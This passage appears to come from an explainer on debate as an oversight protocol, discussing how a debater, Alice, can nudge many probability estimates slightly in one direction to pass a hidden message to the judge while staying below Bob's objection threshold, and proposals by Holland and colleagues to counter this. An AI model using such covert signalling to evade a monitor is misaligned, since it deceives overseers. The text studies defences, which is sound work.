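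Halving limits what Alice can suggest, because she can state only the midpoints of a computation that both sides have agreed on. She has more freedom in the version with probabilities. Bob objects only when one of her estimates is clearly wrong, so she can push many of them slightly in the same direction without giving him grounds to object. She can use the resulting pattern to convey something to the judge that is unrelated to the question.

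Holland and colleagues propose that Bob should also be able to object when Alice's recent estimates are consistently too high or too low. Looking at more estimates together makes smaller shifts detectable, but gives the judge more to check. Such objections wouldn't stop Alice from selectively presenting true evidence about maintenance. Holland and colleagues also suggest restricting who can read the transcript, which could stop a misleading impression from spreading beyond the judge. If the judge must also decide who pays for the repairs, it is safest to hold a separate debate about the cause, so that Bob has a reason to bring up the design fault.
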